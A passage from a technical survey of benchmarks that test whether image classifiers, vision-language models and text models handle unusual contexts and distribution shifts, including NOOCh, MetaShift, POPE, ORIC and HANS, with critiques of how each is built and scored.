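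One reason is that the score uses only images that contain the target, so a category that is large and common in all images can qualify as a cue without being evidence for the target. Comparing the average area of $C$ in images with and without $Y$ would remove such cues. Another reason is that one large cue is enough to make an image a hard negative. A photograph of a city skyline is a hard negative for surfboards if sky covers more than a tenth of it, even though there is no sea.

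### Context as the gist of a scene

The gist of a scene is its overall meaning, which people grasp quickly and which a list of objects may not capture. Madras and Zemel estimate it from the captions. A language model called SBERT turns each of an image's five captions into a vector, so that sentences with similar meanings have similar vectors. The average of the five vectors, $e_i$, represents image $i$. The average of $e_i$ over all training images that contain the target, $m_Y$, represents the target's typical scene. Their cosine similarity is

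$$s_i = \frac{e_i \cdot m_Y}{\lVert e_i \rVert \, \lVert m_Y \rVert}$$

which is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. An image with the target is a hard positive if $s_i$ is below a threshold $\tau$, and an image without the target is a hard negative if $s_i$ is above it. There is no comparison with a typical scene without the target, because Madras and Zemel assume that images without cows have little in common.

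They choose $\tau$ for each task so that this criterion marks as many hard positives and hard negatives as the co-occurrence criterion does. Sample size therefore cannot explain a difference between the two. But matching both counts requires two thresholds per task. For cars both are 0.48, but for cows the threshold is 0.73 for positives and 0.24 for negatives. The labels "unusual" and "usual" then no longer refer to opposite ends of one scale, because a picture with a cow and a similarity of 0.70 counts as an unusual scene for cows, while a picture without a cow and a similarity of only 0.25 counts as a usual one.

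Captions describe the target as well as its surroundings. If a cow is the main subject of a photograph, most of the five captions will mention it, and the similarity to other cow photographs will be high wherever the cow is standing. If the cow is small and far away, the captions may leave it out. The gist criterion therefore partly measures how prominent the object is.

### Where the two criteria disagree

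Two pictures of cows in the paper show this effect. In the first, cows stand on pavement with no grass in view. This picture is a hard positive under the co-occurrence criterion but not under the gist criterion, because the cows are the focus of the image. The second picture, which focuses on a giraffe with several white cows on a grassy field behind it, is a hard positive only under the gist criterion. The classifier trained with ordinary ERM gave the presence of a cow a probability of about 0.6% in the first picture (a loss of 5.2) and about 74% in the second (a loss of 0.3).

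The second picture is unusual because of the giraffe, but the cows are in their ordinary surroundings, and the classifier had little trouble. An image from the airplane task has a different problem: it shows the inside of an airplane and is a hard positive under the co-occurrence criterion because no sky is visible. Nothing in the picture looks like an airplane from the outside, so a classifier may miss it because it never learned that rows of seats are part of an airplane, rather than because it relies on sky.

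The hard negatives for bowls also differ between the two criteria. A picture of a large dinner with many plates but no bowls qualifies under the co-occurrence criterion because it contains a dining table. A picture of a paper plate on a desk has no dining table, but it qualifies under the gist criterion because its captions resemble those of pictures with bowls. The paper plate also looks somewhat like a bowl, so an error on this picture could come from confusing the two objects rather than from the context.

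These are single images picked to illustrate a contrast, but they suggest a check for the whole benchmark. An evaluator could compare hard and easy positives in which the target is the same size and equally visible. Any remaining difference in loss would be better evidence that context matters. COCO's outlines already provide the target sizes.

### How NOOCh came to have twelve tasks

To test whether the criteria find difficult images, Madras and Zemel trained a classifier on each of the 171 tasks. Under both criteria, the average loss in nearly all tasks was higher on hard positives than on all positives, and higher on hard negatives than on all negatives. For the co-occurrence criterion, this result can cover only the 70 or so tasks with at least one cue at $\alpha = 0.05$, because the other tasks have no hard examples.

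Madras and Zemel then ranked the tasks by how much higher the average loss was on hard examples, as marked by the co-occurrence criterion, than on all examples. They excluded tasks with fewer than 50 hard positives or fewer than 50 hard negatives. They also removed four by hand because they resembled tasks with a larger difference: sheep (similar to cow), handbag (to backpack), and bottle and wine glass (both to cup). The twelve remaining tasks are car, bowl, boat, fire hydrant, airplane, cow, backpack, cup, surfboard, tie, sports ball and kite. Applying two criteria to each task gives 24 challenge sets.

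The ranking is flawed if, as described, it pools hard positives and hard negatives. Positives are rare in these tasks, and classifiers tend to do worse on rare labels. Suppose a car classifier has an average loss of 1 on positives and 0.05 on negatives, whether or not they are hard, so context doesn't affect its loss. Cars appear in about 10% of all test images, so its average loss is 0.15. But 62% of the hard examples contain cars, so its average loss on them is 0.64. The task would show a large difference just because the hard examples have a higher share of positives. Computing the difference separately for positives and negatives, then averaging the two, would avoid this. The earlier result is not affected, because it only compares examples with the same label.

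Even with a better ranking, the twelve tasks could not show how much context matters for a typical object, because the selection, like that of WILDS, kept only cases with large effects. It probably also exaggerates these effects, because a task is more likely to be selected if chance has inflated its estimate. The comparison across all tasks with cues provides the evidence about typical objects. The twelve tasks are better suited to comparing training methods, which is what Madras and Zemel went on to use them for. The selection is also less severe than that of ImageNet-A, because it used a network's errors to choose whole tasks rather than individual images.

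The gist criterion produced harder test sets than the co-occurrence criterion, even though Madras and Zemel chose the tasks by co-occurrence, which one would expect to have the opposite effect. Under ERM training, the average AUC on hard examples was 0.826 for gist and 0.865 for co-occurrence, and gist was harder in ten of the twelve tasks. The exceptions were kites, by a small margin, and ties, where the AUC was 0.822 for gist and 0.742 for co-occurrence. Madras and Zemel take the overall result as a sign that the more complex notion of context makes a harder task. Less prominent objects among the gist criterion's hard positives could also explain it.

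### Measuring how far apart two contexts are

NOOCh divides images into hard and easy, but it has no scale for how unusual a context is. *MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) tries to supply one using Visual Genome, a collection of more than 100,000 images with labels for the objects in each. For every class, it forms one subset per accompanying object, such as cats with sinks or cats with fences, and discards subsets below a minimum size, for instance 25 images. It also uses labels for general settings, such as indoors or rainy weather, and for attributes such as colour. This produces 12,868 subsets across 410 classes, with an average of about 200 images per subset.

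The subsets overlap, since one photograph can show a cat with a sink and a faucet. Liang and Zou measure the overlap of subsets $X$ and $Y$ (here sets of images, not inputs and labels) as

$$\text{overlap}(X, Y) = \frac{|X \cap Y|}{\min(|X|, |Y|)}$$

For example, if 100 cat images show a sink, 40 show a faucet and 30 show both, the overlap is 30/40, or 0.75. The subsets of a class form a network with links weighted by overlap, and links weaker than about 0.1 are removed.

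A direct comparison of overlaps would treat all pairs without a link alike. Liang and Zou therefore assign each subset $i$ a point $x_i$ in a way that makes

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2$$

as small as possible, where $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the link. Further constraints prevent all the points from landing in the same place. Strongly linked subsets end up close together, and so do subsets that share few images but have the same neighbours. The distance $d$ between two contexts is the straight-line distance between their points. It depends only on which labels occur together, so two contexts can be far apart even if the photographs look alike.

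In one experiment, Liang and Zou trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs and tested them on 129 images of dogs with shelves. Each training set had 400 images. The training cats always came from images with sofas or beds, and only the context of the training dogs changed.

| Context of the training dogs | Distance from dogs with shelves | ERM accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinets and beds | 0.44 | 84.4% |
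| Bags and boxes | 0.71 | 60.5% |
| Benches and bikes | 1.12 | 35.7% |
| Boats and surfboards | 1.43 | 24.0% |

Accuracy fell as the distance grew, as it did in three other tasks of this type. But distance alone cannot explain an accuracy of 24%, since guessing would give 50%. In the last row, the training dogs are mostly outdoors and the cats are indoors, so a classifier that relies on the setting will misclassify an indoor dog as a cat. The spurious correlation therefore grew stronger with the distance. Training on dogs with boats and on cats that are also outdoors would separate the two effects.

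The test set also contains no cats, so a classifier that always answered "dog" would score 100%, and a small change in how readily it answers "dog" could change the score a lot. Testing on cats in unusual contexts as well would reveal a bias toward "dog". NOOCh needs hard negatives as well as hard positives for the same reason.

Equal distances also do not mean equally harmful shifts. At a distance of about 1.4, ERM accuracy was 24.0% for dogs with shelves, 70.2% for trucks with airplanes and 72.9% for horses in barns. The measure seems useful for ordering shifts within one task but not for comparing tasks. An unseen context can also be harmless. In another experiment, Liang and Zou held out cats with faucets and dogs with frisbees, and the model classified 98.1% of those cats and 96.6% of those dogs correctly.

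A second version of the cat and dog task tests a subpopulation shift. Most training cats are indoors and most training dogs are outdoors, and the share of exceptions varies. The test set has 576 images, balanced between the two kinds.

| Exceptions among 1,700 training images | Average ERM accuracy | Worst-group ERM accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 84.0% | 71.5% |
| 6% | 82.3% | 70.1% |
| 1% | 75.9% | 56.2% |

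This version includes both animals in both settings, so a model that always gave the same answer would score only 50%. However, it is small. If the four groups are equal, each has 144 images, and the difference between 71.5% and 70.1% is two images. The drop to 56.2% is large enough to take seriously. With 1% exceptions, the model had only about 17 training images of cats outdoors or dogs indoors.

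### What wrong labels do to a test of unusual contexts

All of these tests depend on the annotations being correct. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) considered using MetaShift in *SwordBench*, a benchmark of methods for editing the internal representations of vision models, but decided against it. They checked some of its cat and dog images by hand and found several with wrong labels. Their examples include images labelled as dogs with a shelf or a bike and as cats with a sofa or a bed. Some show no animal or the wrong kind, some lack the accompanying object, and some lack both the labelled animal and the object. They give no error rate and did not check the other classes, so it is unclear how widespread the problem is.

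Even a low rate of label errors in the full dataset can become a high one among unusual examples. Suppose 10,000 images are labelled "cow" and 1% of the labels are wrong. Of the 9,900 real cow images, 5% have no grass, which gives 495 hard positives. The 100 mislabelled images are ordinary photographs of other things, and 80 of them have no grass. The test set of cows without grass then has 575 images, 14% of which contain no cow, so a perfect classifier would score only 86%. Mislabelled images often pass the filter because images without cows are less likely to show grass.

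Missing labels have a similar effect on hard negatives. If an annotator overlooks a cow in a field, the image is labelled as having grass but no cow, so it becomes a hard negative, and a classifier that finds the cow is marked wrong. Madras and Zemel found that in the hard negative with the highest loss in the tie task, the person was wearing a tie that nobody had labelled. They report that they did not find many such errors, but one would expect errors to be more common among the images with the highest loss.

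Errors in the context labels make a test easier instead. If the grass under a cow is unlabelled, an ordinary picture of a cow in a field counts as a hard positive. The true effect of context may therefore be smaller or larger than the measured one.

When some test labels are wrong, comparisons between models are more reliable than absolute scores. The four classifiers in the table of dogs with shelves were tested on the same 129 images, so wrong labels cannot by themselves explain a fall from 84.4% to 24.0%, but they could easily explain part of the best classifier's 15.6% error rate. A person could check every image in test sets this small in an afternoon, and publishing the corrected labels would show how much the errors matter.

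### Controlling the context when taking the photograph

Annotations can only mark out combinations of object and context that someone happened to photograph. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues avoided this limit in *ObjectNet* (2019), a set of photographs for testing object recognition, by controlling the background, the object's rotation and the viewpoint when the pictures were taken. The instructions for taking each picture specify these auxiliary variables, so nobody has to reconstruct them from outlines or captions.

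This gives the designer control over the correlation between object and context. If every kind of object appears equally often against every background, the background carries no information about the label, so relying on it doesn't improve a model's predictions. The balanced test set of Waterbirds has the same property, but its images were made by pasting birds onto backgrounds.

Someone has to take every photograph for such a dataset. This is practical for a chair or a hammer, which a person can turn over or carry to another room, but much less so for a cow or an airplane. The designer also has to decide in advance which attributes to vary, whereas evaluators can apply new criteria to COCO's outlines and captions years after the photographs were taken. If a model scores lower on such a dataset than on ordinary photographs, an evaluator can't tell from the score which attribute caused the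 drop, because several differ at once. To isolate the effect of the background, the evaluator would need to compare photographs of the same object from the same angle in different rooms.

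## Do vision-language models recognise objects in unexpected contexts?

Madras and Zemel designed NOOCh for classifiers, which give each label a probability. A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in words, so an evaluator can ask it "Is there a cow in this image?" and compare the answer with the annotations. In a hard positive, the correct answer is "yes" although the scene suggests "no". A hard negative is the reverse, and a model that answers "yes" to one has hallucinated an object. The test's designer usually doesn't know what the model's training data contain, so they have to define "unusual" by what is rare in another collection of images, or by the judgement of a person or another model.

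### POPE and the choice of absent objects

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, built a benchmark of such questions called POPE. They took 500 images from COCO and wrote six questions for each, three about objects in the image and three about absent ones. COCO's annotators looked for the same 80 kinds of object in every image, so an object without an annotation should be absent. POPE has three versions, which differ in how they choose the absent objects:

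- Random: any objects that are not in the image.
- Popular: the most frequent objects in the dataset that are not in the image.
- Adversarial: the absent objects that most often occur in COCO together with the objects in the image.

For a photograph of a laptop and a keyboard, the adversarial version might include a question about a mouse. The versions share their images and their "yes" questions, so any difference in scores must come from the choice of absent objects. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models tested in 2023, was 88.7% accurate on the random version, 81.4% on the popular one and 74.4% on the adversarial one.

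Captions are further evidence that context drives hallucination. When four models described images containing a dining table, 56% to 66% of the objects they hallucinated were among the ten that most often accompany dining tables in COCO. Picking evenly among the 80 objects would give 12.5%. But the ten most frequent objects overall made up 42% to 55% of hallucinations across all images, so part of the effect may come from how common an object is rather than from the table.

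Three of the five models answered "yes" to at least 95% of the questions. POPE's main metric, the F1 score for "yes" answers, is too kind to them, because a model that always says "yes" has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7. Macro F1, here the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", gives the same model 33.3. If the two answers are equally common, $s$ is accuracy and $d$ is the difference between recall on present and on absent objects, then

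$$\text{F1}_{\text{macro}} = \frac{4s - d^2}{4 - d^2}$$

Macro F1 is therefore never higher than accuracy, and it is nearly equal to accuracy unless the model leans strongly towards one answer.

Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel POPE's 500 images for *RePOPE*. Of the "yes" labels, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. A scooter, for example, counted as a motorcycle. The error rate among the "no" labels rose from 0.3% in the random version to 2.2% in the adversarial one, probably because an object that often appears with others is more likely to be present but unnoticed. With corrected labels, the model that had ranked first of 17 by F1 fell to tenth. Many models found more than 90% of the present objects and rejected more than 90% of the absent ones, so POPE has little room to distinguish between them. POPE also has no deliberate hard positives, because its designers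 chose the present objects without regard to context.

### How ORIC selects its questions

Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, set out to test both kinds of error. They also start from COCO, and choose the questions as follows:

1. For each image, they compute the total area that each kind of object covers and split the kinds at the median. The larger half serves as context, and the smaller half supplies the objects to ask about.
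2. For the "yes" questions, they give GPT-5 the names of the context objects, without the image, and ask about each of the smaller objects. The objects for which GPT-5 answers "no" are candidates, and they pick among these at random.
3. For the "no" questions, they use CLIP, a model that turns images and sentences into vectors so that matching pairs have similar vectors. CLIP first finds another image that closely resembles the original. It then scores how well each absent object fits that similar image, using the sentence "an image contains" followed by the object's name. The highest-scoring objects become the questions.
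4. Each pair of images gives two questions of each kind. The benchmark has 1,000 images and 2,000 questions, half with the answer "yes".

In Madras and Zemel's terms, the auxiliary variable is GPT-5's answer for present objects and CLIP's score for absent ones. Both are less transparent than the area of grass in a picture. The prompt asks whether GPT-5 "can determine" that the object is present, so a "no" may mean that the object is unlikely or just that GPT-5 cannot tell. When Li, Ling and colleagues checked 150 "yes" questions by hand, they rated 82 as strongly incongruous and 65 as borderline, and found 3 errors, so nearly half of the hard positives are only mildly unusual.

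### The pilot with paired questions

Before building the full benchmark, Li, Ling and colleagues took 50 POPE questions about objects that fitted their scenes. They kept each image and its correct answer but asked about a different object. For a baseball field, they asked about a vehicle instead of a bat. For a field with a cow, they asked about a sheep instead of a truck, both of which were absent. Macro F1 fell from 96–100 to about 60 for all four models tested, including GPT-5.

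With 50 questions and an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is 6.9 points, so the pilot is too small to rank the models, but a drop of about 40 points is much too large to be noise. Li, Ling and colleagues argue that visual difficulty cannot explain the drop because the images are identical, but the questions ask about different objects. The vehicle may be smaller or less visible than the bat, and a cow looks more like a sheep than like a truck. They also chose the replacement questions by hand, and the original questions were easier than POPE as a whole. GPT-5 scores 100 on the originals and 88.56 on all of POPE.

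### Results on the full benchmark

The drop is much smaller on the full benchmark. The table shows macro F1 on POPE and ORIC for five of the 18 vision-language models and one of the two detectors (networks that locate objects named in a text). The last two columns refer to ORIC.

| Model | POPE | ORIC | Present objects found | Absent objects rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.03 | 79.55 | 74.6% | 84.7% |
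| GPT-5 | 88.56 | 78.61 | 70.9% | 86.6% |
| InternVL3-9B | 88.68 | 76.87 | 71.6% | 82.4% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 87.00 | 74.83 | 81.7% | 68.8% |
| Emu3-Chat | 86.66 | 64.78 | 49.2% | 82.4% |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro (detector) | 84.99 | 72.48 | 91.7% | 55.1% |

(For GPT-5's absent objects the paper prints 88.62%, but its other figures imply 86.62%.)

Eleven of the 18 models scored between 60 and 77. Three scored about 34 or less because they gave the same answer to nearly every question, so their scores don't measure the effect of context. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, scored highest, but its lead over GPT-5 is about one standard error, too small to treat as a real difference.

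An ablation gives better evidence about context than the comparison with POPE. Li, Ling and colleagues replaced one kind of selected object at a time with randomly chosen ones:

| Model | Present objects found: random choice | Chosen with GPT-5 | Absent objects rejected: random choice | Chosen with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.5% | 71.9% | 96.1% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.0% | 74.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% |
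| InternVL3-9B | 80.9% | 68.8% | 97.8% | 81.8% |

These models score 9 to 12 points lower on the selected objects than on randomly chosen ones when the object is present, and 12 to 16 points lower when it is absent. The table also shows that the three best models lean towards "no" even on randomly chosen objects, so unusual contexts are not the cause. Wrong labels may make this tendency look stronger than it is, because a model that correctly answers "no" about an image wrongly labelled as containing a motorcycle is counted as having missed one.

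Part of the drop on present objects could come from their size, since ORIC takes its questions from the smaller half of the objects in each image. Small objects make up 44.8% of ORIC and 27.6% of POPE. GPT-5 found fewer objects of every size on ORIC:

| Object size | Share of POPE | Share of ORIC | GPT-5 on POPE | GPT-5 on ORIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 27.6% | 44.8% | 78.2% | 67.9% |
| Medium | 34.9% | 41.2% | 88.5% | 71.7% |
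| Large | 37.4% | 14.0% | 94.3% | 84.3% |

Weighting by these shares gives an overall recall of about 88% on POPE and 72% on ORIC. If GPT-5 had kept its POPE recall for each size but faced ORIC's mix of sizes, it would have found about 85% of the objects. The change in mix therefore explains roughly 3 points of the 16-point gap. Context probably explains much of the rest, though objects in unexpected contexts may also be hidden or blurred more often.

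Edited photographs can avoid this problem because the designer chooses which object goes into which scene. In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025), the surrounding scene helped models identify objects that fitted it but interfered with identification when the objects did not fit.

Li, Ling and colleagues also sorted the errors that three models made under all four wordings of the question, by whether the expectation came from the scene as a whole, from one or two accompanying objects, or from a nearly complete set. They conclude that scene-level expectations are the greatest challenge. But scene-level cases make up 46% to 50% of the sorted errors and 49% of the questions they had sorted by hand, so these cases do not seem to be any harder for the models than the others.

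### How far to trust the scores

GPT-5 helps to select the questions and is also one of the models under test. This resembles the problem with ImageNet-A, although GPT-5 was given only names when selecting. The selection may disadvantage models that associate the same objects with each other as GPT-5 does, and GPT-5 itself most of all. The ablation suggests that this effect is small, since the selection lowered GPT-5's score on present objects by 9.6 points, compared with 8.7 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 12.1 for InternVL3-9B. Repeating the selection with a different language model would settle whether GPT-5 is at a disadvantage.

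COCO's images have been public for more than a decade, so many of the models have probably trained on some of them. This training should raise their scores, so it cannot explain the errors, but it could change the models' ranking.

The quality of the labels is harder to judge. Li, Ling and colleagues found 6 faulty questions in a sample of 300, or 2%. This is surprisingly few, since unusual examples tend to have more label errors, and Neuhaus and Hein found that 9.3% of POPE's "yes" questions, whose labels come from the same dataset, were wrong. The gap may be due to how strictly each group judged doubtful cases. The "no" questions may also be wrong, because CLIP tends to give high scores to objects that are in the image, including those the annotators overlooked. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found that most label errors in Pascal VOC, another photo dataset, were objects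 nobody had annotated, many of them small.

People also relabelled 200 of ORIC's questions. Qwen3-VL-8B's macro F1 against these labels was 78.63, close to its score with COCO's labels, so wrong COCO labels probably don't account for most of its errors. However, Li, Ling and colleagues do not report how often the human answers matched COCO's, so it is unclear how close to 100 a perfect observer would score.

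### Training on unusual contexts

Li, Ling and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 questions of the same type, made from COCO's training images. The model wrote eight answers to each question. Each answer earned one point for being correct and one for following the required format, and training made the answers with above-average scores more likely. Macro F1 on ORIC rose from 79.55 to 82.79. Most of the gain came from absent objects, where recall rose from 84.7% to 89.8%. Recall on present objects rose only from 74.6% to 75.9%, so the model is now more biased towards answering "no".

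ORIC contains only hard examples, so, as with a Waterbirds test set without matching backgrounds, a model could score well by answering "yes" when an object seems out of place and "no" when it seems to belong. Training on such questions could teach a model to do this. Results on other benchmarks are some evidence against this. Macro F1 rose from 87.48 to 90.49 on AMBER, which has questions about objects, their attributes and their relations, and from 69.37 to 69.81 on HallusionBench, which has questions about visual illusions and figures. But each test used only 200 questions, so the gains amount to about six answers on AMBER and about one on HallusionBench. Testing the trained model on POPE would show more directly whether it still handles ordinary contexts. Training a second copy on 600 ordinary questions would show whether the gains came from the unusual contexts.

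### Newer models and other tests

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the most recent results on whole objects in *DO-Bench*. They generated 124 scenes, each with one object that does not belong there, and removed an object that does from each. Accuracy was 85.7% for GPT-5.2, 85.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 88.5% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. These figures are not comparable with ORIC's, because many of the questions begin with a misleading hint, such as a claim to be certain that the object is absent. Even with neutral questions and close-up views, GPT-5.2 missed 12.5% of the objects that were present. These views show little of the scene, so some of GPT-5.2's errors must have causes other than the wider context.

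In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger expectation by removing an essential part of an object, such as an airplane's engines, from each of 118 photographs. The models could answer that the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible.

| Model | Part reported visible in original photographs | "Not visible" after removal (correct) | "Hard to see" after removal | "Clearly visible" after removal |
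|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.9% | 75.4% | 1.7% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.2% | 57.6% | 16.9% | 25.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.3% | 44.1% | 39.8% | 16.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest accuracy of the ten models tested but was the least likely to call a missing part clearly visible, so the ranking depends on whether "hard to see" counts as a full error. Telling GPT-5.2 that an object detector had not found the part raised its accuracy only to 64.4%. Guo and colleagues present the dataset as a small diagnostic test, not a measure of how common such errors are.

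A low score can also come from a strict metric. *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested older models on generated pictures that violate common sense, with six questions per picture. By the paper's formula, a picture counts as correct only if all six answers are right. GPT-4.1 scored 60%, compared with 96% for people. If errors are independent, a score of 60% means that about 92% of individual answers were correct. GPT-4.1 scored 86% on ordinary pictures, but some of the questions were different, and models could answer one type correctly about 95% of the time without seeing the picture. Objects in the wrong setting were among the easier violations for most models, and objects in an impossible state, such as burning ice, were the hardest.

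As of early October 2026, there appear to be no published results on how well the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, recognise objects in unusual contexts. The ORIC scores of GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-8B are not a reliable guide to how these newer models would perform.

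## How are such tests built for text, and what do they show about language models?

For text, test designers can use auxiliary variables such as the dataset a sentence comes from, the words two sentences share, the grammar rules behind a question, or the date of an article, in place of an image's background or camera angle. In WILDS, CivilComments uses the identities a comment mentions, and Amazon uses the user who wrote a review. No language model in the results below is newer than 2023, and most are much older, so the scores do not show how current models would do, though the methods for building the tests are less dated.

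### A second dataset for the same task

The easiest auxiliary variable to obtain is the name of the dataset. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) keeps the training data for eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of English-language tasks, and adds 15 test datasets that have the same labels but come from other sources. For example, a model trained to classify sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative is tested on reviews from Amazon, Yelp and Flipkart.

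Yang and colleagues fine-tuned 19 pretrained models on the GLUE data, which means that they continued the training of models that had already learned from large amounts of text. The average score fell by about 20% of its in-distribution value. ELECTRA-large, the best model, went from 89.2 to 74.6. People who had seen only instructions and a few GLUE examples went from 87.1 to 80.1. (The introduction gives 81.3 for the second figure, but the scores on the individual tasks average 80.1.)

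Shifted data may be harder, as with the wheat fields, and the human scores help estimate how much of a model's drop this explains. People don't need GLUE to learn what a positive review is, so their drop of 7 points probably reflects harder examples, noisier labels and different labelling conventions. If these factors affected ELECTRA-large equally, they would explain about half of its drop of 14.6 points. This estimate is rough because people and models can find different examples hard, and Yang and colleagues describe the human scores on three tasks as provisional.

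The gap between ELECTRA-large and people also varies widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. ELECTRA-large did better than people on the new sentiment datasets (94.7 against 92.4). Almost half of its total deficit comes from judging whether sentences are grammatical, where it scored 37.9 and people scored 59.0.

### Choosing datasets by distance and difficulty

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, object that earlier benchmarks, including GLUE-X, chose datasets mainly for their popularity, so some of the shifts were hardly shifts at all. A model that they fine-tuned on Amazon reviews was 90.9% accurate on other Amazon reviews and 92.7% accurate on IMDb movie reviews. Their own benchmark, BOSS, has three requirements:

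1. The training dataset must be large and varied, so that a model can learn the task and not just the habits of one source.
2. The test datasets must come from different sources and differ in meaning. To measure this, Yuan and colleagues turn every text into a vector with a language model called SimCSE, average the vectors of each dataset, and compute the cosine similarity of the averages.
3. The test datasets must be difficult. Among candidates from the same source, Yuan and colleagues prefer the one that causes the largest drop in performance.

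The table shows how this worked for sentiment, with Amazon as the training dataset. The accuracy figures are for T5-large, a pretrained model fine-tuned on Amazon.

| Candidate | Source | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSC | Product reviews | 86.0 | 95.6% | No |
| DynaSent | Adversarial sentences | 57.3 | 47.4% | Yes |
| Yelp | Reviews | 49.2 | 89.3% | No |
| IMDb | Movie reviews | 36.7 | 92.7% | No |
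| SST | Movie reviews | 33.7 | 75.2% | Yes |
| SemEval | Twitter | 24.7 | 49.9% | Yes |

Similarity predicts accuracy poorly here, with a rank correlation of only 0.37 over the six candidates. DynaSent is closer to Amazon than IMDb is, but accuracy on it is 45 points lower. DynaSent is a collection of sentences that were difficult for existing models, so it resembles ImageNet-A more than it resembles a new source of reviews. DSC and IMDb may look easy partly because they have no neutral reviews, which are often the hardest to classify.

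BOSS covers five tasks, each with one training dataset and three test datasets. Yuan and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with larger models that they only prompted. The table gives results for the fine-tuned reference models and for text-davinci-003, a 2022 OpenAI model prompted with a few examples from the training dataset. The OOD figures are plain averages over the three test datasets.

| Task | Training dataset | Test datasets | Fine-tuned: ID | Fine-tuned: OOD | Prompted: ID | Prompted: OOD |
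|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon | DynaSent, SemEval, SST | 90.9 | 57.5 | 84.6 | 73.7 |
| Toxicity | Civil Comments | AdvCivil, Implicit Hate, ToxiGen | 88.6 | 59.6 | 78.2 | 68.3 |
| Entailment | MNLI | ANLI, ContractNLI, WANLI | 89.4 | 45.5 | 71.2 | 53.2 |
| Finding names | Few-NERD | CoNLL, E-NER, WNUT | 79.9 | 54.2 | 48.6 | 48.5 |
| Finding answers in a passage | SQuAD | AdversarialQA, NewsQA, SearchQA | 93.1 | 50.8 | 82.3 | 60.6 |

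The fine-tuned models did better on all five tasks in distribution, but the prompted model did better on four of the five out of distribution. Yuan and colleagues conclude that developers should fine-tune a small model when they have enough data from the right distribution, and otherwise prefer a large prompted one.

However, the comparison is biased against the fine-tuned models, just as ImageNet-A is biased against its reference networks. The fine-tuned model's sentiment scores are identical to those of the T5-large model whose errors helped select the test datasets. Yuan and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody outside the companies knows which of these datasets are out of distribution for large models.

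One of their experiments suggests that the shift was not the main difficulty for the prompted model. They replaced the Amazon examples in its prompt with examples from the dataset under test, which should have helped if the problem was unfamiliarity with that dataset. But accuracy fell from 68.9% to 65.1% on SemEval and from 77.2% to 74.0% on SST, and rose only from 74.9% to 75.7% on DynaSent. This is weaker evidence than a test-to-test comparison would give, because a few examples in a prompt don't do as much as training.

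### Word overlap without entailment

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test around a single suspected cue, whereas a new dataset differs from the old one in many ways at once. The task is natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). They suspected that models answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis.

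The usual training data encourage this. In MNLI, a large dataset for the task, the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis in 2,419 training examples, and it entails the hypothesis in 2,158 of them (89%). In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, so a model can handle these with a second cue. Excluding those 133 examples, word overlap gives the right answer 94% of the time, about as often as the background indicates the right type of bird in the Waterbirds training set.

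The test set, HANS, has 30,000 examples generated from 30 templates. The premise always contains all the words of the hypothesis, but it entails the hypothesis in only half of the examples. HANS covers three versions of the cue:

- Lexical overlap: the words match in any order. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor".
- Subsequence: the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced".
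- Constituent: the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept".

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailed | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention (ignores word order) | 72 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
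| ESIM (reads words in sequence) | 77 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN (uses a parse tree) | 67 | 95 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT (pretrained transformer) | 84 | 97 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

All four models had an overall accuracy between 50% and 55% on HANS, which looks like guessing. Splitting the results by label shows that they answered "entailment" almost every time, whereas a model guessing at random would be right about half the time on both entailed and non-entailed examples. Crowd workers made errors at similar rates on both kinds, with 75% accuracy on entailed examples and 77% on the others. Three linguists averaged 97% overall.

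The artificial sentences alone cannot explain such one-sided errors, but they make HANS a narrow test. McCoy and colleagues limited the effect of unfamiliar language by using only verbs that appear in the relevant constructions at least 50 times in MNLI.

They also showed that the training data were a large part of the problem. After they added 30,000 examples from the same templates to MNLI, BERT scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its accuracy on MNLI did not fall. To check whether BERT had just memorized the templates, they left some of them out of the added data. On sentences such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", accuracy rose from 25% to 97% although BERT had not trained on that template. But when they left out entailed passive sentences, accuracy on these fell to 0%, probably because the remaining passive sentences were all examples of non-entailment and BERT learned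 to use the passive as a cue for it.

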